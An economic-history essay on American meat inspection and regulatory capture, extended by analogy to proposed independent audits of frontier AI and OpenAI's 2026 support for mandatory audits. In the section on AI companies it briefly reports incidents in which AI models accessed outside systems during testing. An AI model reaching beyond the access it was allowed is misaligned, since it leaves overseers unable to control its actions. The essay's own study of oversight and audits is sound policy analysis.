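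James Dorsey was the largest of these dealers. He started small in 1904 and eventually traded some 20,000 cattle a year, about half of them tuberculous, with customers in nearly every state and in Canada and Mexico. Many of the cows had false health certificates. At Dorsey's trial, a veterinarian named Alexander Tyler admitted signing blank test forms, at 75 cents a head, for Dorsey's men to fill in. The Bureau of Animal Industry estimated that Dorsey had introduced tuberculosis at 10,000 or more places among the nation's dairy herds.

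Buyers and state officials tried most of the remedies that did not require a federal inspector. Most lawsuits failed because it was hard to prove when a cow had caught the disease, and Dorsey could always say it was infected on the train or in the buyer's barn. A few plaintiffs won, but they recovered far less than the losses he had caused, and his legal defense cost him much of his fortune.

Reputation also failed to keep Dorsey honest, though in theory a large dealer with a name to lose should be. He had modern barns, advertisements in the leading farm journals and satisfied customers nearby, nine of whom testified for him. He cheated mostly small, distant buyers who would deal with him only once. When the journals refused his advertisements, he sold through other people.

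The certificates failed because the seller chose and paid the veterinarian, and Illinois hardly supervised either of them. Tyler was in his sixties, so the threat of losing his license did little to deter him.

Several states stopped accepting the signatures of ordinary Illinois veterinarians, and by 1914 at least a dozen had restricted Illinois cattle. Those measures hurt honest sellers along with Dorsey. In 1910 Illinois dairy cows sold for 11.5 percent more than Wisconsin ones, but by mid-1914 they sold for 7 percent less. Honest breeders, farmers and railroads pressed for federal action.

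On October 1, 1914, the USDA quarantined five counties in and around Chicago and stopped nearly all cattle traffic there except to slaughter. Illinois imposed its own quarantine and sent out 135 assistant veterinarians to test cattle and help enforce it. The federal quarantine lasted 22 months, and the premium on Illinois cows returned. Olmstead and Rhode put little weight on these prices because the series was volatile and other factors may have affected it. Buyers may also have paid more simply because fewer of the cows were sick. Still, these prices are the closest thing in the case to a measure of how trust fell and recovered.

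Dorsey's case is better evidence on Law and Libecap's question about the courts than anything in the history of canned meat. Even criminal law was hard to use against him. An 1884 act had made it a crime to knowingly ship a diseased animal across a state line, but prosecutors could seldom prove what a dealer knew. In 1918 a jury convicted Dorsey of mail fraud instead. He received an eight-year sentence, which President Wilson later cut to four years.

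The story gives weaker support to the case for an inspection stamp. The Bureau received a complaint naming Dorsey in May 1910. When Minnesota's state veterinarian wrote again that autumn, the Bureau's chief told him to take the matter up with Illinois, and four more years passed before the quarantine. From 1917 a national campaign tested herds across the country and sent 3.8 million reacting cattle to slaughter, with only partial compensation for their owners. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the campaign returned about ten times its cost to the livestock industry and saved tens of thousands of lives. But it worked by removing sick animals, regardless of what shoppers believed, and it did not make everyone trust the inspectors. Olmstead and Rhode (2019) recount in *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* that some Iowa farmers rioted against the testing and the authorities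 imposed martial law.

### The same disease in the packinghouse

Libecap had argued that neither a documented information problem among consumers nor a domestic health threat was a principal reason for the meat inspection act of 1891. Olmstead and Rhode disagree. The Bureau's first report, in 1884, discussed the danger of eating meat from tuberculous cattle and called for an examination of every carcass. In December 1890 a House committee listed six diseases and parasites that threatened human health, including tuberculosis and trichinosis. Olmstead and Rhode concede that the threat to exports was the immediate reason Congress acted, but they argue that European governments were demanding a health measure that most of them had already adopted at home.

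They also count what inspectors found after Congress made inspection compulsory. Between 1906 and 1916, federal inspectors retained 1,256,000 cattle for tuberculosis, or 1.8 percent of all those slaughtered, and condemned 288,000 of them. Tuberculosis accounted for 68 percent of the cattle they condemned. They also sent more than 500,000 hogs to the rendering tanks because of tuberculosis. Inspectors therefore kept a lot of diseased meat off the market, but we can't tell from these figures how many people would have fallen ill from eating it, because milk was the main route of infection.

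The public-interest view also holds that the packers changed their minds and praised inspection after 1906 because they had learned that it was good for business. In their 2019 paper, Olmstead and Rhode find little evidence that industry captured the Bureau before the Second World War. They write that the Bureau "often captured the industries it regulated", because business leaders came to see what federal rules did for trade and productivity. Supporters of inspection already hoped for such benefits in 1879, when the Senate debated a bill to put inspectors at the ports to certify that animals for export were free of contagious disease. Opponents killed the bill, partly because they did not want political appointees to be able to ruin a merchant's sales. A less charitable explanation for the packers' praise is that the law suited the large packers from the start.

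### The argument carried over to AI

In September 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience in London that "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*). Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, made the same comparison at the TED conference in April 2025, in *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar comparison from within the industry when he told the BBC in October 2026 that every carton of milk in a grocery store is subject to safety rules and inspection, and that AI faces fewer requirements (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*).

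These sayings compare how much regulation two products face, but they don't establish whether regulation is why people trust sandwiches. The speakers also proposed different remedies. Russell wanted governments to forbid certain behavior, such as an AI system copying itself, to pull offending systems from the market, and to fine their developers 10 percent of annual revenue. These measures are closer to condemning meat than to labeling it. Smith asked for independent evaluators, an "emergency brake" and compulsory incident reports.

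Two texts make the argument more fully. *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, an essay from the company Forum AI, predicts a "meatpacking moment" for AI. Forum AI evaluates AI models, with a major focus on political bias, so it stands to gain if outside testing becomes normal.

The other text is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for independent audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The Decoder put the institute's funding at $7.5 million. Several co-authors work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, and they too have an interest in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AI faces less rigorous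 outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

Together, the two texts make nearly all of the case for compulsory audits and labels. Each premise below is marked with the kind of evidence that could test it.

1. *Historical.* Before 1906 packers largely vouched for their own meat, and some of it was dirty or falsely labeled.
2. *Economic.* When buyers cannot judge a product, neither their choices nor the sellers' concern for reputation will keep quality up, and careful producers lose out to careless ones.
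3. *Historical.* Compulsory inspection and truthful labels made meat safer and led buyers to trust it, without crippling the industry.
4. *AI.* People who use AI products are in the position of those meat buyers, because AI companies mostly test their own models and keep many of the details confidential.
5. *AI.* Independent experts with access to inside information could judge AI systems accurately enough for their verdicts to be worth having.
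6. *AI.* Doubts about safety now hold back the use of AI.
7. *Economic.* Audits must cover all the leading companies, since otherwise careful ones bear a cost that careless ones avoid.

If all seven hold, compulsory audits with published results should make AI safer and lead more people to use it.

The historical premises come mostly from Forum AI, which gets several facts wrong. The essay says Roosevelt's investigators confirmed "everything" in *The Jungle*, which they did not. It credits the Pure Food and Drug Act with reforms that, for meat, came from the Meat Inspection Act. It also repeats the embalmed-beef story without mentioning that two official inquiries rejected it. These mistakes don't undermine the first premise, because the filthy floors and false labels are well documented. The third premise, that inspection led buyers to trust meat, is weaker because the essay offers no sales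 figures or other evidence of how people behaved after 1906.

Brundage and colleagues give more support to the economic premises. They expect "adverse selection" in AI, another name for the lemons problem, in which careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make the same promises at less expense. They also cite two precedents that may be better than meat inspection. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread from company to company and could last for years. Leaders of the young American aviation industry championed the federal safety law of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their full commercial potential without it.

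The weakest premise is probably the fifth, that auditors can judge accurately. Nearly every veterinarian accepted that tuberculosis in a gland was a sign of disease, but no sign of political bias in an AI model is as widely accepted. Safety is not much easier to judge. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and say that the two highest are not yet feasible, and that changes to a system can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks. Nobody yet knows what share of unsound AI systems an auditor would pass.

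On the sixth premise, they write mainly about businesses, government agencies and insurers that hesitate over AI. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* ranks safety and security among the biggest barriers to widespread beneficial use. That may well be true for a hospital or a ministry, but it does not show that ordinary consumers are holding back for the same reason, or that a label would change their minds.

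These texts also offer less support for compulsion than the comparison with meat would suggest. Forum AI's essay says it took "an actual act of Congress" to get consumers what they needed, but recommends private certifiers, "not necessarily the government". Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight. They hope for wide participation, but none of their eight recommended next steps is a general legal duty to be audited. Instead, they look to government purchasing rules and insurance to get companies to participate.

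A private certifier whom the company selects and pays resembles, at least on paper, the veterinarians who signed for Dorsey's cows more than the federal inspectors of 1906. To guard against this danger, Forum AI wants assessors with no financial stake in the result, and Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Whether such safeguards are enough depends on how private certifiers have behaved in other industries.

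## The view that inspection was accepted because it served the large packers

A week after Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act, a trade journal carried a boast from Armour & Co. that "nobody in this country will give the law heartier support than we will". Newman quotes this boast and also describes how hard the packers had worked in June to change the bill. On the public-interest view, the packers had come to see that a trustworthy inspection stamp was good for trade. The rival explanation is regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or agency to serve the firms it regulates. A large packer might gain from inspection because taxpayers would pay for a seal that helped sell its meat, and because new sanitary rules would burden small plants more than big ones.

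### Three accounts of what the packers wanted

In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that big business wanted federal regulation in these years because mergers and private agreements had failed to hold down competition. According to *Gabriel Kolko's "The Triumph of Conservatism"*, a review by the pseudonymous Marx-lover (2018), Kolko traced the demand for meat inspection to the European export trade, not to reformers, and held that the large packers had pushed for better inspection for at least twenty years. The laws of the 1890s did not reach many small packers, and the large ones resented the disadvantage. On this account, *The Jungle* merely helped the large packers get what they already wanted.

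The economist Gary Libecap studied the earlier inspection act of 1891 in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1991), published in a journal the following year. He ties the act closely to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and both laws drew on local slaughterhouses' and farmers' fear of the large packers. Much of the pressure for the 1891 act came from these opponents, but the large packers also backed it, to protect their exports. In Libecap's account, the small firms were more likely than the large packers to have hoped to use inspection against competitors.

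The butchers had already tried something similar in the states. According to Newman, in 1889 they lobbied twenty legislatures to require that inspectors see animals alive before anyone sold the meat. In Massachusetts, for example, this apparent health measure would have kept out chilled carcasses from Chicago, because inspectors there would have had to see the animals alive.

Newman agrees with Kolko that the 1906 act favored the large packers, but not that they set out to obtain such a law. In his account, they "played the defense". Reformers, veterinarians and competitors proposed hostile laws, and the packers lobbied to change each one into a law they could accept or even profit from. He denies that they ever lobbied for a government-enforced cartel.

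Kolko wrote from the left, and Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which favors free markets, so people with different politics have been suspicious of the 1906 act. Newman sets himself a demanding standard of proof, which requires a historian to show first that a group lobbied for a law in order to benefit, and second that the law benefited the group and harmed the public. For the second part, he relies on a fall in the number of interstate packers and a rise in the large packers' profits after 1906. The first part depends on what the packers asked for over two decades.

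### From refusal to praise

In the early 1880s the large packers hesitated to support even export inspection, because asking for it would seem to admit that their meat was unsafe. They became more willing once they saw they could present it as an extra check on meat that was already good. In 1883 Philip Armour invited a government scientist to examine hogs at his plant. The next year Emery Storrs, a Republican politician who worked for the packers, lobbied for voluntary export inspection at the packers' expense.

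Yet Storrs and the packer Nelson Morris fought the 1884 bill that created the Bureau of Animal Industry. Opponents of the bill called the veterinarians who wanted it "unscrupulous office-seekers". The packers were willing to buy a certificate but did not want a permanent agency with power over diseased animals.

In 1889 Europe was still largely closed to the packers' pork, and they wanted inspection at the taxpayers' expense. An 1890 bill would have stationed inspectors at the ports and required salted meat to spend sixty days in salt, which would have forced the packers to change their methods. Armour & Co. sent a lobbyist, William Campbell, to Congress, where he had the inspections moved to the Chicago plants and the rule on salted meat limited to countries that insisted on inspection. The *Chicago Tribune* then reported that the packers found the law "entirely satisfactory". Philip Armour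 was also content with the broader act of 1891.

In 1898 an Armour representative said that "the packers themselves do not seek the inspection", since they knew their meat was good, but that it served as "a guarantee by the government". By 1906 J. Ogden Armour, the new head of the company, was using the guarantee against his competitors. He wrote that inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy" on the large packers' meat, while smaller companies sold theirs without it.

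The guarantee also cost the packers money in a way they had not foreseen in 1891. If an inspector condemned a cow, the packer lost most of its value, while an uninspected competitor could sell a similar animal for food. Newman reports that the large packers reduced their losses by secretly selling condemned meat to Americans, until Congress penalized the practice in 1895. This is hard to reconcile with his general account of a safe industry slandered by rivals, but it gives the large packers a motive for wanting inspectors in their competitors' plants.

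The packers opposed the Beveridge bill of May 1906, even though it provided for inspection of all meat in interstate and foreign trade. Louis Swift, the head of Swift & Co., and Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., worked on the substitute bill with Wadsworth and William Lorimer of Chicago, another Republican on Wadsworth's committee. Lorimer promised that the committee would never approve Beveridge's version, "not if Little Willie can help it".

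Wilson spoke for the large packers at the House hearings. He had "no objection" to as many inspectors as the government liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He said that good inspection "from the hoof to the can", the President's phrase, was to the packers' advantage. He also complained that small firms without inspectors lost nothing to condemnation and so had "a tremendous advantage" in selling their meat.

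Wilson was less accommodating about the government's powers. In testimony of June 6 quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings against regulation, he said the packers would do anything reasonable to keep their plants clean. But he feared "complications" if the Secretary of Agriculture became the judge of what was sanitary, because the Secretary might call in outsiders whose competence the packers doubted. He also opposed giving the Secretary a say in how the packers constructed their buildings, since they already had to satisfy state, city and insurance rules. The Cry Wolf Project's *Meat Inspection Act of 1906* includes another industry statement, which opposed putting the business "in the hands of theorists, chemists, sociologists, etc."

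In his letter to Wadsworth, which The Leavenworth Times printed, Roosevelt wrote that the House substitute "suits the packers, who object to a thorough inspection". If the packers were as eager for regulation as Kolko believed, Roosevelt was badly wrong about what they wanted.

A comparison of what the packers sought in June with what they got supports Newman more than Kolko, though not entirely.

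| Issue | What the packers or their allies sought | The final act |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspection | The Treasury should pay | The Treasury paid |
| Date on canned meat | No date | No date |
| Small packers in interstate trade | Inspection | Inspection, as in Beveridge's bill |
| Sanitary rules | Limits on the Secretary's power | The Department set the rules |
| Disputed rulings | Appeal to a federal court | No such clause |

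The packers' lobbying mostly reduced what the bill would cost them, and they lost the dispute over control. They did not have to lobby for the inspection of their smaller interstate competitors, because the bill they were fighting already required it. "Playing the defense" is therefore a fair description, but Newman's further claim that their lobbying turned the act into a weapon against small firms is weaker. If the act did hurt small firms, Beveridge's original bill would probably have hurt them too.

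The packers' praise for inspection after the law passed does not prove much about their motives either. Meat sales had fallen, and complaining about inspectors would only have frightened customers again. Armour & Co. therefore had good reason to sound enthusiastic whether it had won or lost the fight over the law.

### Who should pay

The packers' side answered Roosevelt's call for a fee on each animal by saying that others would end up paying it. According to one statement in the Cry Wolf Project's collection, any unnecessary expense would fall on the public, and "Either the consumer or the producer must stand it". This is economically plausible, since a packer could charge more for beef or offer less for cattle. But if packers could pass on the whole fee, they had little reason to care who paid it, which makes their resistance harder to explain.

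The fee would have been small, since inspection cost about 4 cents an animal in 1907, when an old dairy cow might bring $20 as meat. Condemnations probably cost the packers more. Olmstead and Rhode's figures for 1906 to 1916 imply that inspectors condemned about 0.6 percent of the cattle they examined. At $20 a carcass, that is an average loss of 12 cents per animal slaughtered, less whatever the packer recovered from grease and fertilizer. This rough estimate suggests that Wilson's complaint about uninspected rivals concerned an expense large enough to matter.

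Small and large interstate packers would have paid the same fee per animal, so public funding did not favor the large ones in that respect. Local butchers outside the federal system would have paid nothing under either plan, so Congress removed one disadvantage that inspected packers would have had against them when it moved the cost to the Treasury. Newman adds that the Department could refuse to send an inspector to a plant it thought too small to justify the expense, and free inspection did not help the owner of such a plant.

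Sinclair objected to the subsidy as well. Econlib (2010), an economics website, quotes his complaint that federal inspection was "historically established at the packers' request" and that the people paid for it "for the benefit of the packers". Writers who share Kolko's view like to quote this because it comes from the man who usually gets the credit for reforming the industry. But the complaint describes the export inspection of 1891 better than the 1906 act, which the packers did not request. Sinclair's stronger grievance was that the new law did nothing about the packinghouse workers' wages, hours or injuries.

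### What two Senate votes can show

Lobbyists' letters and testimony show what people asked for, but not who influenced Congress. Law and Libecap tried to measure that influence using two Senate votes on food and drugs legislation. The first, on March 3, 1903, was on whether to consider a bill much like the later Pure Food and Drugs Act, and 32 percent of the votes in their data were in favor. The second, on February 21, 1906, was on the bill that became that act, and 71 percent were in favor.

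For each vote, Law and Libecap ran a probit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes vote when the others stay the same. The factors covered the senator's party and ideology and characteristics of the senator's state. Some measured business interests, such as the output of patent medicines, which the bills would have regulated. Others recorded whether the state made straight whiskey or the cheaper blended kind, whose makers feared that a labeling rule would force them to reveal trade secrets. To measure the strength of reformers, Law and Libecap used dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted controls on medicines containing alcohol, and an index of evangelical Protestantism.

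The table gives the main results as percentage-point changes in the probability of a yes. For medicines and dues, the change is for a state one standard deviation above the average.

| Feature of the senator's state | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Made straight whiskey | +42 | +39 |
| Made blended whiskey | −13 | −2 (not significant) |
| High output of patent medicines | −12 | −3 (not significant) |
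| High temperance dues | +5 (not significant) | +15 |

In 1903, senators tended to vote with the businesses in their states. By 1906, the opponents' influence had faded and the reformers' had become visible. Senators from states with many physicians, who competed with patent medicines, were somewhat more likely to vote yes that year. Law and Libecap attribute the change to journalism, particularly a series on patent medicines that began in *Collier's* in October 1905. They conclude that producers, reformers, officials and the press all helped pass the law, and that the press broke a deadlock among the others.

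This reading is sensible, but two votes are weak evidence for it. The 1903 vote was only about whether to take up the bill, and by 1906 Roosevelt was pressing Republicans for a law, so journalism was not the only thing that had changed. The statistical contrast is also weaker than it looks, because estimates that are significant in one year and not in the other may differ only by chance. If the two regressions are treated as independent, neither the change in the estimate for temperance dues nor the change in the estimate for patent medicines is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

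The study offers only an analogy to the meat act. It does not measure the large packers' influence, and the 1906 vote took place three months before Beveridge introduced his bill, when *The Jungle* had only just appeared as a book. A similar study of the meat act would be difficult because the serious bargaining took place in a House committee and the House then passed the compromise almost unanimously. With so few votes against, a regression would have little variation to explain.

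Law and Libecap also studied how the food and drugs law was enforced after it passed. Harvey Wiley, whose Bureau of Chemistry enforced the law, at first favored the makers of straight whiskey and of food without preservatives. After he resigned, career officials with weaker ties to those businesses ran the bureau, and the advantage the businesses had expected over their competitors did not last. The reformers were disappointed too, since patent medicines largely escaped control. Companies that help to write a law may therefore fail to capture the agency that enforces it. The packers, who lost the argument over who would set the sanitary rules, may have had even less influence over the agency that inspected them.

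### AI companies that ask for audits

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked Congress to regulate it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules that included independent assessment. Six days later Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind. The bill's sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Sina Finance, *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方*, 2026).

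Critics soon made an argument like Kolko's about AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) observed that OpenAI was asking Congress to require what a well-funded laboratory already does. As federal law, these practices would become a minimum that a large company "steps over" while a smaller one has to build a department to meet it. The libertarian magazine Reason recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had conceded in 2018 that a company as large as his had the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one just starting might find it harder.

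Lehane's post anticipates this charge by proposing that the rules cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems, not startups or researchers far from the frontier, and that they avoid "entrenching incumbents". Lehane also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the laboratories now largely set their own rules. Exempting smaller developers makes this a better answer than the packers could have given in 1906, when the new act covered even small packers who sold across state lines. But the exemption does not help a company that has just reached the frontier, which is the newcomer the established laboratories have most reason to fear.

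Safety advocates defend the mandate on other grounds. Brundage and colleagues fear that careless developers will undercut careful ones, and a rule that binds all the leading companies would prevent this. A careful company would want such a rule for that reason, so OpenAI's support does not count against the argument, but a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would want the rule too.

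The stronger suspicion is about what companies might get in exchange for accepting audits. In June 2026 members of Congress released a bill that combined twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kolko described the federal laws of the Progressive Era as a "bulwark against state regulations". Law and Libecap quote a Chicago wholesaler who wanted a national food law because he needed "a lawyer for each State".

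OpenAI's record on state AI rules is mixed. In September, Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had earlier declined to endorse, and wrote that common rules should not mean "freezing requirements in place". The Next Web notes that the company said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions, and that its president, Greg Brockman, backs a political group that campaigns against state AI rules, though with his own money.

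The timing is equally ambiguous. Lehane attributes the change of position on the California bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities. But The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the appeal to Congress also followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers had accessed outside systems during testing, and that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Either alarm about its own models or a wish to reassure investors could have prompted OpenAI to ask for rules at that moment.

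Positions that go against the company's interests would be better evidence. CBS News reported that OpenAI supports only "parts" of the FRONTIER Act, so it would help to know which parts it wants to delete and what wording it sends to the sponsors. In 1906, the clause that let packers take inspectors to court was better evidence of the packers' aims than Armour's praise was. It would also be informative if OpenAI kept supporting audits in a bill that left every state law in force, or if it accepted outside auditors and published their unfavorable findings before any law required it.

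The hardest test is whether OpenAI would let somebody else stop a release. In June it proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models but argued that regulators should not decide whether companies could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). By September Lehane was calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, without saying who would enforce them. Wilson had likewise welcomed any number of inspectors but resisted the Secretary's power to judge his plants. The resemblance does not prove bad faith, since someone who sincerely wants safe AI may doubt that officials can judge it. But a veto over new models would burden the leading laboratories most, because they have the most to release, so a company that campaigned for one would be hard to accuse of merely burdening its rivals.

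## What inspection did to sales, exports, prices and small packers

If the mark of inspection restored trust in meat, sales should have recovered once Congress made it compulsory. If the law mainly served the large packers, their small competitors should have lost business and meat should have cost more. Both predictions can be roughly checked against trade and government figures, although some of the most quoted numbers come from people with a stake in the answer.

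### Exports after 1891

American meat exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900, according to Newman. Congress passed the export inspection act early in this period, and the act almost certainly helped end European bans on American pork, which ten years of diplomatic complaints had failed to do. Germany lifted its ban on September 3, 1891, less than three months after the Bureau of Animal Industry began its microscopic examinations, and Houck records that Denmark, Italy, France and Austria soon followed.

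As Newman writes, Germany went on protecting its own producers, but by other means. In 1894 several German states, along with Denmark, Belgium and France, closed their borders to American cattle, citing Texas fever and other diseases. Governments that had accepted a certificate for pork three years earlier still found reasons to keep out live animals.

The reopened pork markets can explain only part of the $55 million rise. In its busiest year, fiscal 1898, the Bureau examined 120 million pounds of pork under the microscope. Even at 10 cents a pound, probably a generous price, that pork was worth only $12 million, and in an average year the Bureau examined less than a third as much. Most of the growth must have come from other meats or from customers such as Great Britain, which had no comparable ban on pork. Government certificates may have helped sales there too, but the 1891 act forbade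 ships to leave with uncertified beef, so we can't tell from the number of certificates whether British buyers cared about them.

A later episode is easier to interpret. Until 1922 Americans sold hardly any fresh pork to Great Britain. Early that year the two governments agreed on a modified inspection stamp with a special certification, and in the next full fiscal year the Bureau certified about 20 million pounds for the British market. Houck worked for the Bureau and was proud of the result, but such an abrupt change is unlikely to be a coincidence. In 1922, as in 1891, the stamp satisfied a government that could stop the meat at the border, so neither case shows that it reassured shoppers.

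### Exports after 1906

Exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, and Newman blames *The Jungle*. If he is right, eight years of compulsory inspection failed to repair the damage abroad. But Houck's figures, for fiscal years ending on June 30, make Newman's explanation doubtful.

| Fiscal year | Meat certified for export (million pounds) | Cattle slaughtered under inspection (millions) | Hogs slaughtered under inspection (millions) |
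|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 (old laws) | 619 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| 1907 | 1,358 | 7.6 | 31.8 |
| 1908 | 1,546 | 7.1 | 35.1 |
| 1909 | 1,182 | 7.3 | 35.4 |
| 1910 | 815 | 8.0 | 27.7 |
| 1911 | 975 | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| 1912 | 1,114 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| 1913 | 977 | 7.2 | 32.3 |
| 1914 | 904 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| 1916 | 1,896 | 7.4 | 40.5 |
| 1919 | 3,492 | 11.2 | 44.4 |

The certified weight more than doubled in fiscal 1907, almost certainly because the new law brought more products under certification, so the 1906 figure is not comparable with the rest. The weight reached its pre-war peak in fiscal 1908, two years after the scandal. Because the decline did not begin until 1909, Sinclair is unlikely to have caused it by frightening foreign customers.

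A shortage of animals explains some of the later decline in exports. In fiscal 1910 inspected plants slaughtered 22 percent fewer hogs than the year before, and certified exports fell by 31 percent. Both had recovered at least partly by 1912. The shortage does not explain 1909, when exports dropped by almost a quarter while the number of hogs held steady. Cattle became scarcer after 1910, and a growing population at home also wanted meat.

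Congress also removed the tariff on foreign meat in October 1913. The Bureau passed 197 million pounds of imported meat in the remaining nine months of that fiscal year and 245 million pounds the next year. A country that imports so much meat probably has less to export, regardless of how foreign buyers view its inspection.

Exports reached $198 million in 1916 and $698 million in 1919, because the war left Europe needing food and unable to be selective about its source. The dollar figures exaggerate the boom, since the value rose tenfold between 1914 and 1919 while the certified weight less than quadrupled. By 1921 exports had fallen to $157 million. American meat carried much the same stamp throughout, so export values are a poor measure of trust in it.

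### What American shoppers did

The evidence on American buyers is weaker. Newman reports that meat sales fell after *The Jungle* appeared but does not say by how much. No good measure of consumer trust in meat exists for these years, because nobody polled shoppers and the Bureau counted animals slaughtered rather than meat sold in shops.

The fall in demand for meat was not deep or long enough to reduce slaughter at inspected plants in fiscal 1906. That year ended on June 30 and so included the whole scandal, from the book's publication to the signing of the act. Inspected plants slaughtered 42.9 million animals, up from 40.2 million the year before, and the number of cattle rose by 13 percent. A good autumn may have offset a bad spring in these totals, and packers could have kept canning meat that they couldn't immediately sell.

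The comparison no longer works after June 1906, because hundreds of plants then came under inspection for the first time. Inspected slaughter grew by another 9 percent between fiscal 1907 and 1909, but the number of plants also grew. The figures would fit equally well if the stamp had reassured the public, if the public had lost interest in the scandal, or if people had never stopped eating meat for long. Choosing between these explanations would require monthly sales of stamped and unstamped meat in the same towns before and after the law, which neither Newman nor Houck provides.

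The closest evidence of how much buyers valued inspection is a price premium from the 1890s, when some meat carried the government seal and some did not. Newman reports that the seal let the large packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for "each product", by which he presumably means each pound. Houck estimates that a mature hog yielded about 200 pounds of pork, so the premium would have been worth 25 to 50 cents a hog. If the premium was real, buyers valued the seal at several times what inspection cost in 1907, which was about 4 cents an animal.

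But the source of the premium is unclear. Newman's listed sources for the passage include a *Chicago Tribune* article of March 31, 1891, and a trade history published in 1952. Inspection in Chicago did not begin until June 1891, so if he took the figure from the article, it was a forecast. The large packers also had brand names and better refrigeration, either of which could have raised their prices. Houck provides some independent support for a premium, reporting that in 1897 a House committee proposed to charge packers for inspection, arguing that inspected meat had "market advantages" over other meat. The bill failed, and its supporters were looking for a reason to collect fees, but they evidently expected Congress to believe the argument.

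The stamp probably helped to sell meat in the 1890s. The buyers who paid extra may have been wholesalers and exporters, who could use the certificate in their own business, rather than families.

### From 923 packers to 300

Newman's most striking figure is that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Of the sources he cites, the most likely origin is the March 26, 1910 issue of The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, which reported on packers' testimony. The packers were probably testifying to the Senate Select Committee on Wages and Prices of Commodities, which held hearings from February to June 1910, published that year as *Investigation relative to wages and prices of commodities*. If so, the senators wanted to know why food had become expensive, and packers had every reason to blame the law. The magazine, however, had supported the 1906 reform,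 and in October 1906 it called the meeting at which more than 100 meat companies founded a national association.

By contrast, the Bureau counted nearly five times as many inspected plants in fiscal 1908 as in 1906. A newspaper summary of the law's first seven years, *Millions of Pounds of Meat Condemned*, reported about 700 inspected slaughterhouses, and by 1923 the Bureau was inspecting 867 plants. Since only small exempt shippers could legally send uninspected meat across a state line, 300 packers would have had to own more than two plants each on average. That is possible, because the large packers had plants in several cities, but the number of plants did not collapse.

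Even so, the Bureau's figures do not rule out that the law hurt small firms. If 923 separate companies really were in the interstate trade in 1906, they had at least 923 plants, but only 708 plants had inspection the following year. At least 215 companies must then have given up interstate trade or continued under the exemption for retail butchers. This fits a September 1906 report in The National Provisioner that the Department of Agriculture made firms stop selling to other states if it thought them too small to be worth an inspector.

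The 923 figure is weak because, before October 1906, a packer could ship uninspected meat without applying to the Bureau. The government therefore probably had no complete list, and someone in the trade must have estimated the total. The counters may also have defined "packer" more narrowly in 1910 than in 1906.

Not every firm that left interstate trade closed. Such firms could still sell within their own states, where Farrington estimated that butchers outside federal inspection killed about 26 million animals in 1907. Newman writes that the law drove smaller competitors "out of business", but even an exact count of interstate packers could not establish that.

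His claim about the burden of compliance is better supported. George McCarthy, a packer whose testimony the magazine printed in 1910, complained that the rules required separate machinery for jobs one machine had done before. For example, a plant needed separate facilities for pure lard and lard compound. Such costs weigh more heavily on a plant that makes less lard. Houck, who defends the rules, confirms that keeping edible and inedible products in separate rooms often meant "extensive structural changes". The large packers had newer buildings and less to alter.

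I doubt another complaint from the small packers, who said in 1908 that inspectors with quotas to fill were wasting an "immense amount" of cheap meat.

 Over the law's first seven years they condemned fewer than one carcass in 200.

Small firms had also been disappearing before 1906. Newman counts 872 U.S. slaughtering and meatpacking establishments in 1879, 1,367 in 1889 and 1,080 in 1899, and attributes the drop in the 1890s to the 1891 act. This is unconvincing because, according to the Bureau of Animal Industry, only 46 slaughterhouses had inspection in fiscal 1894, and the rest could still sell to other states without it. The depression that began in 1893 probably hurt small firms, and, as Libecap points out, cheap refrigerated beef had been displacing local slaughterhouses since the 1880s.

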